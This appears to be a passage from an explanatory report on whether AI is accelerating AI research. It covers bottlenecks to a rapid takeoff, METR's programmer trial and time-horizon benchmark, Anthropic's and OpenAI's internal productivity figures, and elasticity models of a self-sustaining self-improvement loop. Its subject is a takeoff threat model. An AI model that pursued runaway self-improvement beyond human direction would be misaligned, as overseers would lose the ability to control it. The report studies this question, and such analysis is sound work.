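Companies could also shorten the rounds. They can improve a model repeatedly after its main training run, and more efficient methods let them reach the same ability with a shorter run. But a company that uses every gain in efficiency to train a better model will not get a shorter run. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence about how far either approach could go.

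The physicist-style model in Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows why even modest shortening would matter.

Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, measures how much further improvement each small gain eventually leads to. If a gain leads to another twice as large, the effect can at most double in each development cycle, however much research a laboratory does. At that rate, six-month cycles would multiply the effect fourfold in a year, and one-month cycles about 4,000-fold. Burtsev finds that this process can be strong for a while and then fade as improvements within one approach to AI become harder to find.

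### Working in parallel

Millions of AI researchers help only if they can usefully work at the same time. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. However many engineers join the team, they cannot double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, usually several times over. The standard equation omits this limit, so it could give a doubling of software quality in 30 seconds.

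AI research has the same difficulty. Each step of a training run uses the result of the previous step, so extra chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once but don't necessarily make any one experiment finish sooner. Researchers also have to divide up the work, learn from one another and combine their results. AI systems can share code and notes instantly, which should help a great deal. But copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together.

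In a small experiment described in *AgentRxiv* (2025), three automated laboratories working in parallel reached given levels of accuracy sooner than one working alone. However, they repeated some of one another's work, and the total cost rose from $92 to about $280. Three laboratories are too few to show what would happen with a million researchers, but the gain was already proportionally smaller than the increase in spending.

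The long-run outcome depends on how quickly the tools for dividing and combining research improve. If they improve as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual predictions hold. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology as a whole, Trammell finds that an explosion still occurs, only later. If they improve more slowly still, automation speeds up research but doesn't keep it accelerating. He thinks automated research will probably produce an explosion anyway, but hardly anyone has measured these rates. One test would be to give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time and see when additional agents stop helping.

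### Preventing, delaying and capping a takeoff

A limit can prevent a rapid takeoff only if it takes hold before research has become much faster. A shortage of chips for experiments is the most likely to do so. If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips is close to zero, a million new researchers add almost nothing, even with better data and coordination. The evidence for such a low value is weak, but no other limit would stop the process so early. Slow progress in efficiency or poor tools for working in parallel could also prevent self-sustaining acceleration.

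Automation could bring a large one-off speed-up even if the acceleration doesn't sustain itself. Suppose it makes research ten times as fast on the first day, and the pace then halves every year. The first year would still bring about seven years of progress at the old rate, which is an intelligence explosion as defined here. To rule out a rapid takeoff, a bottleneck has to both keep that first jump small and stop it from growing.

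Data collection, long training runs and tasks that need people are more likely to delay a takeoff. Laboratories can work on all three, and each may get easier as AI improves. But a rapid takeoff lasts only about a year, so losing a few months to training and a few more to gathering data could stretch it to two or three years. Tasks that need people may mostly delay its start, because a laboratory that still relies on people has not fully automated its research.

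A minimum time between generations of AI would limit how fast a takeoff could go, and the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and available data would limit how far it could go. These limits rule out infinite growth, but they would keep AI close to human ability only if the limits themselves were close to human ability. In the example where each three-month round added the square of current ability, ability grew more than a thousandfold in a year, even though the rounds never got shorter.

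## 2025 to autumn 2026: how much AI helps with AI research in practice

No company had a fully automated laboratory in 2026, so the bottlenecks such a laboratory would face were still hypothetical. But researchers could measure how much AI helped the people who still ran the research, and in the first careful measurement, it slowed them down.

### A trial with programmers

In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers, who supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI. Programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks where they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

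Random assignment makes it unlikely that harder tasks explain the result. But the study had only 16 participants, and its 95 per cent confidence interval was wide, from 2 to 39 per cent. The participants also had less to gain from AI than most developers because they knew their own code so well, and they were writing ordinary software, not training AI.

A tool that often works can still waste time. Suppose a programmer gives a three-hour task to an agent (an AI system that uses tools to work through a task by itself) and does the task by hand if the agent fails. An agent that succeeds 46 per cent of the time saves 83 minutes on average, before counting the time spent explaining the task and checking the result. If that takes 20 minutes, the programmer gains about an hour, but if it takes an hour and a half, the programmer loses about seven minutes.

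METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with more programmers and newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) explains why METR stopped trusting the method. Programmers who returned from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 per cent less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought these figures were too low because some programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who did take part held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand, which are probably the tasks AI helps with most. People who ran several agents at once were also hard to time.

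METR concluded that AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it had only weak evidence of how much. The 19 per cent slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025, so it is a poor guide to agents that can work for hours. The finding about programmers' beliefs is less dated. If they can misjudge a tool's effect by that much, surveys of AI companies' staff also need to be read with some caution.

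### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, doesn't rely on anyone's sense of their own speed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.
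4. The 50 per cent horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses one half.

The curve amounts to a rule about odds:

odds of success = (h/t)^k

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and k measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and k = 1, the agent succeeds on 67 per cent of one-hour tasks, 33 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon is 30 minutes.

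A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. An agent's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

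*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. Later studies estimated faster growth. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated separate rates for 2024 and the first part of 2025. *METR Time Horizons* (early 2026) put growth at about tenfold a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (November 2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours for public models.

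| Period or date of estimate | Time to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3× |
| 2024 | 6 months | 3.9× |
| 2025, to August | 4.4 months | 6.5× |
| Early 2026 | 3.6 months | 10× |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10× |

The last two rows are the same. Growth in the horizon sped up a great deal between 2024 and early 2026, but these estimates show no further speed-up, and no slowdown, during 2026, when companies were handing far more of their research to agents. *METR Time Horizons* had predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, took up a sizeable share of spending on computing.

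### A measure under strain

METR needs long tasks to measure long time horizons well, and it had few. In January 2026 it expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, including 31 that last eight hours or more, up from 14, but these were soon too few. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the uncertainty interval for the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. By May METR was warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable.

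When an AI completes nearly every task in the collection, its estimated horizon depends heavily on the shape of the curve beyond the hardest tasks. METR reported in March that correcting a single modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent but changed older models' horizons less.

The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Such an error would not affect the doubling time, because multiplying every horizon by the same amount does not change their growth rate. The doubling time would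 be biased, however, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make the human times for those tasks too short. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

The November update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. On coding and optimisation, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. They did much worse at designing new tests of AI. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a good test is a normal part of AI research, so a model with a 27-hour horizon on tasks with checkable answers may still fail at fairly short tasks that the research requires.

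### Anthropic's figures

AI companies can observe their own research directly. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Company leaders had publicly said 90 per cent or more, but their figure included scripts and experimental code that never reach the main codebase.

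The most quoted number is that engineers were producing eight times as much code as before. The baseline is unclear, because the report's opening compares 2026 with 2021 to 2025, while the detailed account compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code was for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they don't mean the next model will arrive four years sooner.

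Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that, on standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. In a simple model, researchers spend a constant share s of their time on code, and code and other work can replace each other moderately well (an elasticity of substitution of 1). Eight times as much code then multiplies output by 8^s, which is 2.8 if coding takes half their time, 2 if it takes a third and only 1.2 if it takes a tenth. The gains are smaller if code is a poor substitute for the rest of the work.

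Anthropic also asked 130 research staff in March how much they produced with its best model compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, citing METR's evidence that programmers overestimate such gains. In METR's trial, they did so by a factor of about 1.5, taking 119 minutes for work they thought had taken 80. Correcting for the same error would reduce Anthropic's fourfold gain to 2.7-fold, but nobody knows whether its staff, who are different people with better tools, overestimate by the same amount.

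Another chart shows Claude's success rate on the most "open-ended" tasks rising by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May. Anthropic defines an open-ended task as one without a clear specification, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, so these tasks can be short or long. A session counts as a success if another copy of Claude judges that Claude clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. An engineer still chose the problem, so the success rate doesn't measure the share of research that Claude can do alone. In Anthropic's example, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the cause in about two hours, where a person would have needed two or three days.

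### Experiments and judgement

Anthropic's controlled tests measure the ability to carry out research separately from the ability to choose what to do. In one test, Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so real training would not become 52 times as fast, but the test is still a sound way to compare models with each other and with people.

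In a more open test, Anthropic had AI agents study how well a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0 per cent meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100 per cent meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 per cent in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97 per cent after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people chose the question and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

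Choosing the next step is harder to test. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A judging model that was shown how the session ended rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the person's 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview's better 64 per cent of the time. Picking moments where the person had chosen badly favoured the models. On 127 other moments where the person had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 per cent of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent suggests that the models' judgement is improving, but replacing the researchers' choices with the models' would have made many good decisions worse.

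Code review had already become a bottleneck at Anthropic because people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it, so the company had Claude review every proposed change as well. Outsiders can't check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### OpenAI's figures

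OpenAI published more detail about failures. In September 2026, its *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By then, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day that people in the research organisation worked.

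Human direction still mattered a great deal. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of the agents' output. Researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but the company had also bought many more chips, so the increase wasn't all due to agents.

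In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* estimated the share of tasks that agents completed without help. Between March and October, that share rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. The next table adds figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026).

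| Kind of work | Completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication (all tasks) | 69% |
| Analysis (all tasks) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (all tasks) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

OpenAI warned that part of the improvement since March could come from changes in what researchers delegate. For example, suppose an agent completes 79 per cent of monitoring tasks and 25 per cent of the hardest coding tasks, and does only these two kinds of work. If monitoring grows from a fifth of its work to three fifths, its overall completion rate rises from 36 to 57 per cent, although the agent is no better. Changes in delegation could also make the improvement look smaller than it is, since OpenAI had found in September that researchers were giving agents longer and higher-level work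 as the agents improved.

Researchers valued the help. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices. To keep the best coding agents for three months, the median researcher said they would give up 40 per cent of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its computing power. If the staff answer was right, six people with agents were worth about ten without, a gain of roughly two thirds per person. That is well below Anthropic's fourfold figure, but the questions differ, and a team that keeps its agents still has to share the same chips.

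The ideas still came mostly from people. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports that the pretraining researchers on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September model, credited people with every central idea. For its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one said that an idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. These are the recollections of a handful of people, and it is hard to tell who had an idea in a conversation. But they suggest that AI contributed far more labour than insight, as it did in Anthropic's tests.

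### Why benchmarks run ahead of real work

OpenAI's agents did far worse than one might expect from METR's horizons. An agent with a 27-hour horizon should complete a large majority of three-hour tasks, but OpenAI's completed fewer than half.

Much of the gap comes from METR's tasks, which are designed to be self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists other differences from real work that METR acknowledges, including that few tasks penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. In real research, an agent that launches a large training run with the wrong settings may waste days of computing and cannot simply try again.

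Automatic scoring can also overstate how much of an agent's work is usable. METR found that project maintainers would reject about half of the code that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark. At that rate, an agent that passed the tests on 80 per cent of tasks would produce usable work on only about 40 per cent.

METR and OpenAI also measure task length differently. METR times skilled people who have about as much background on each task as a new employee. Someone who works on the same code every day would finish sooner, so a four-hour task on METR's scale might take a company's own researcher one or two hours. Finally, OpenAI counts only tasks that agents completed without help, and an agent can fail a task it could otherwise do because of a vague request or a broken tool.

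METR's odds rule can be used to estimate how quickly the gap is changing. The estimate here treats OpenAI's two bands as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Length at which half would succeed | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |

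On this estimate, the horizon for unaided work at OpenAI grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. METR's horizon, doubling every 3.6 months, would have grown 3.8-fold over the same period. AI was therefore improving quickly at real work, but faster on the benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also argues, from 80 per cent success rates, that the gap is widening.

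Judging by the levels, the gap probably stayed at roughly tenfold or a little more. Anthropic puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model of early 2026, at 12 hours, about 14 times OpenAI's real-work figure for March. METR's 27 hours in November is about 12 times OpenAI's figure for October. METR had changed its tasks in between, so the small drop from 14 to 12 means little. If the horizon for real work keeps doubling every five months, it will reach 27 hours about a year and a half after October 2026.

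That projection relies on four percentages and a changing mix of tasks, so it could easily be wrong by a year. It is also a projection of when AI will succeed half the time. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that capability benchmarks may not reflect how much research companies have really automated. They propose tracking other quantities, such as the share of research spending that goes on capital instead of people. OpenAI's data on tasks and spending are a start.

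### Public trends

If AI were greatly speeding up AI research, public data should eventually show faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for it in four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (a single score that combines many benchmarks), METR's horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning problems).

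Epoch AI fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to one that becomes infinite at a finite date, to the early part of each record. It used them to predict the next six months, then moved the starting point forward and repeated the test. Three of the four measures had accelerated. The best description was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep bending upwards did nearly as well, so the data don't show whether progress sped up once or keeps accelerating.

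WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies had not been training them for. Its data from before reasoning models also cover only about a year, which is too short to detect a modest change. The three measures that did show acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best, so progress may have been steadier in other areas.

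Progress sped up with the first reasoning models in 2024, when Claude was still writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code. That timing counts against AI's own help as the original cause, and a new training method explains the change better than a feedback loop does. AI may have helped to keep up the faster pace later, but a straight trend line through the reasoning models would look much the same if people had done all the work.

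In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR used public records from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, rather than benchmarks, to study whether language models had increased the rate at which people make discoveries. Discoveries are a better measure than lines of code because they are the goal of research, but they are hard to count fairly. In the first weeks of an Anthropic security project, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software flaws, enough to greatly increase any count of flaws. Such flaws may have been in old code for years, though, and finding them faster does not show that anyone is finding better ways to train AI.

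Records of algorithmic improvements bear most directly on the takeoff question. One is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. In April, METR sorted its improvements into those made by people and those made by agents. Contests like this show who made each advance, which company reports usually don't. However, a trick that saves seconds on a model that trains in minutes may not help a training run that lasts three months.

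## July to November 2026: whether the acceleration sustains itself

By spring 2026 most public measures showed AI progress speeding up, but none could show whether the faster pace would last. A self-sustaining acceleration would continue even if companies stopped hiring people and buying chips. In September, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors assessed whether AI had reached that point. In November, METR published its findings from eleven weeks at Anthropic.

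### The strength of the loop

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop with three links. Research effort produces better software, better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 per cent. Multiplying the three elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop.

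Suppose that 1 per cent better software makes AI 2 per cent more capable, that 1 per cent more capable AI adds 0.5 per cent to research effort, and that 1 per cent more effort eventually makes software 0.6 per cent better. A 1 per cent gain in software then leads to a further gain of 0.6 per cent (2 × 0.5 × 0.6), which leads to another of 0.36 per cent, and the gains shrink towards zero. If the product were above 1, each gain would be larger than the one before.

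For real AI, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is:

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is r again, except that research effort now includes chips for experiments as well as people. Software efficiency had been tripling each year, and so had staff and experimental computing, so the return is ln 3 ÷ ln 3 = 1. The 6.5 comes from Epoch AI's data on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. Each 2.7-fold increase in training compute has gone with a rise of about 6.5 points, or about 4.5 points per doubling. Cunningham and colleagues assume that an equal gain in software efficiency raises the score by the same amount.

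The middle number is unknown, and it must be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent, for the product to exceed 1. This threshold reflects how quickly research gets harder. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips that has just gained one ECI point needs about 15 per cent more research effort to gain the next point equally fast. If the improved AI provides exactly that much, progress continues at the same pace. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have been at the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

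### Nine per cent a point

Nobody had measured the middle number directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimated it by comparing two dates. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain in output. Spread over 16 points, that is a compound gain of about 9 per cent per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). This is below 15 per cent and puts the strength of the loop at about 0.56.

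The comparison is rough because the fourfold gain comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is very likely too high. It also describes people's output, and people are only one input to research. The table shows how the result changes if we replace one or two of the numbers with other published figures.

| Assumption | Gain per ECI point | Threshold | Strength of the loop |
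|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 9% | 15% | 0.56 |
| Staff gained 2.7-fold, after correcting for overestimation | 6% | 15% | 0.40 |
| Labour is a third of research effort | 3% | 15% | 0.19 |
| Software improves 2.5-fold a year | 9% | 18% | 0.47 |
| Software improves tenfold a year | 9% | 7% | 1.18 |
| Tenfold a year, and labour is a third | 3% | 7% | 0.39 |

One change is enough to push the loop's return above 1. Tenfold yearly progress is Anson Ho's best guess, so it isn't an extreme assumption. But research effort may have grown faster than threefold by 2026, which would lower the return again. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The correction for labour seems the hardest to avoid, because Cunningham and colleagues themselves say research output rises by less than people's output on individual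 tasks.

The 9 per cent is also an average over 16 points, and the gain per point has probably been growing. If the gain had grown linearly from zero, the sixteenth point would have added about 17 per cent, above the threshold. So even if the published average is right, the loop could have become self-sustaining by the end of the period. Cunningham and colleagues conclude only that the feedback was not strong enough in September and seemed to be getting stronger.

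They also give reasons why the acceleration might weaken. AI helps most where a computer can quickly check the result, such as in making finished models run faster, but these gains have limits. Software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Gains in one part of training also stop helping once another part becomes the bottleneck, so this kind of progress comes in spurts.

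METR tested one such limit in July with the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which human labour costs roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. Agents found the first, easy improvements much more cheaply, but they stopped finding new ones after a few thousand dollars of computing, so buying more AI labour beyond that point did little. More capable agents might find harder ones, but the test does not measure that.

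### Costs, theorems and the case for a sudden change

The same month, the futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam was more sceptical, estimating that the loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If he means the same quantity as Cunningham and colleagues, his estimate puts the loop's strength between 0.1 and 0.2.

Naam gives most weight to what AI can do without help. OpenAI's agents still failed at most research tasks that take a person a few hours, and an Anthropic chart showed AI collaborating on or leading more than 90 per cent of research tasks but completing none of them autonomously. Cunningham and colleagues instead started from how much more people say they produce with AI. Counting labour as a third of research effort lowers their estimate to 0.19, closer to Naam's. Naam's measure is also hard to pass, because an agent that needs a person's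 help once an hour completes nothing alone, even though it may let that person do several times as much.

He expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive eventually, but with diminishing returns, and he doubts it could become a runaway process without a major conceptual breakthrough. He makes an exception for fields where results are easy to check, such as formal mathematics and parts of programming, and AI is already superhuman in some of these.

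The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that AI progress had accelerated, but that each unit of it had required more research spending than the one before. They also fitted a model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That alone doesn't settle the question, because the 15 per cent threshold already allows for it. The cost figures matter more, because if a unit of progress costs more even after AI has helped with the work, a company with a fixed budget would slow down.

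But a unit of progress can also cost more because companies are rushing and their researchers duplicate one another's work. And a cost trend from years when AI contributed little is weaker evidence about 2026, when AI wrote most of the code.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied to arguments like these by pointing to AI's recent progress in mathematics. In 2023 leading models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI goes from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years in any field where it can check its answers and practise thousands of times. He thinks AI research is such a field, because it rewards persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring subjects.

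Patel then expects algorithmic progress to become radically faster. An AI working day and night at ten times human speed does about 42 times as much in a week as a person working 40 hours, which he rounds up to 50.

His history is a good reason not to extrapolate from what agents could do in the summer of 2026. In mathematics, a low success rate quickly became a high one, and the gain in research effort per ECI point could jump in the same way. The history is weaker evidence that the loop would sustain itself. People trained the models that learned mathematics, using more chips each year, so the models' success shows that ability can rise abruptly, but not that research then keeps accelerating. New training methods also cost much more to check than formal proofs. If labour is a third of research effort and the number of chips stays the same, 50 times as much research labour raises total effort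 only 3.7-fold.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

All these estimates relied on public data, whereas METR had access to Anthropic's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens.

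METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research gets harder and progress depends heavily on growing computing power. After seeing the evidence, most of its staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They still disagreed, and METR said it would not be surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

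The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic had earlier put the acceleration at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Three of these finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* People who looked only at public models therefore had less reason to think progress had sped up. In September, for example, Naam could still argue there was no sign of it.

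METR was confident that training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic was using more of it, but a steady increase only sustains the old pace. To double the pace, training compute would have to start growing much faster. If software efficiency triples each year and training compute grows 4.5-fold, about the industry's long-run rate, effective compute grows 13.5-fold. Doubling that pace means growing 182-fold a year (13.5²). If software kept tripling, training compute would have to grow about 61-fold a year, which anyone with access to the company's records would notice.

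METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but called the estimate substantially uncertain. If that is right, the AECI figure implies that Anthropic's pace without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times the old one, instead of 1.9 times. Other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up, but that these don't explain why it lasted.

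The survey results sound more dramatic. In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff who used the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because individual productivity gains don't speed up the whole company by the same factor. Interviews suggested that most of the gain came from AI assisting people rather than working fully autonomously, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon contribute more.

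The doubling in the polls matters more than the level, if it is reliable. At the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, research effort grows by 15 per cent per ECI point, so it doubles over about 4.5 points. If the polls measured research effort, and the internal model was less than 4.5 points better than Mythos 5, the loop was already above 1. But the polls measured people's impressions of their own work, and METR's trial with programmers had shown such impressions to be unreliable.

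METR also looked for anything that would hold Anthropic back over the next twelve months, and found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, chips for experiments or data. It had little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more detailed information.

### Objections to the doubling

Outsiders can check very little of this because of Anthropic's redactions. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement more than it should. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drove the speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In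 his full statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints, he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks.

There is some reason to trust METR's staff, because they had no financial stake in the answer and their views moved away from what they had expected. But even with full access, METR and Anthropic researchers could interpret much of the hidden evidence in more than one way. Others can partly examine the 1.9 figure, which is a measurement, but they can only accept or reject the 80 per cent figure because it is an expert guess.

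Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate also varied with the method of analysis, from 1.1 to 2.9, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

METR itself warned that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to its normal pace would look like an acceleration. If that normal pace is 30 per cent faster than Anthropic managed in those years, the acceleration factor drops from 1.9 to about 1.5.

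AECI also consists mostly of tasks whose answers are easy to check, which are the ones AI learns fastest. This is a serious objection to any claim that AI is improving twice as fast at everything, but a weaker one to the takeoff argument. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the loop needs only the abilities that improve AI software, so it could speed up while AI's usefulness in the rest of the economy grew at its old pace. The important question is then how much of AI research is easy to check. Agents were still poor at parts of that research, such as designing new tests.

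METR also listed errors in the other direction. Some growth rates seemed to have risen again recently, and automating more of the research could speed it up further.

The objection most relevant to a self-sustaining loop came from some critics who observed that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI but was speaking for himself, noted that METR had ruled out only training compute as the cause of the speed-up. Anthropic also needs chips to run the AI that writes its code, generates its data and analyses its experiments, and every leading company had greatly increased its use of chips for such work since 2025. If Anthropic doubles the number of AI workers by doubling the chips they run on, METR would be right to say that AI caused the speed-up, but the speed-up would end when the company stopped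 buying chips.

### From a doubled pace to a loop

Doubling the pace requires a much larger increase in labour. Ajeya Cotra (2026) sets out the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If each used to supply half of it and training compute keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If software supplied two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. She allows for a range of 2 to 3.
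2. Software progress depends on labour and on chips for experiments. If they matter equally and only labour increases, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in progress, which gives 4 to 9.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the gain has to be larger still, perhaps tenfold.

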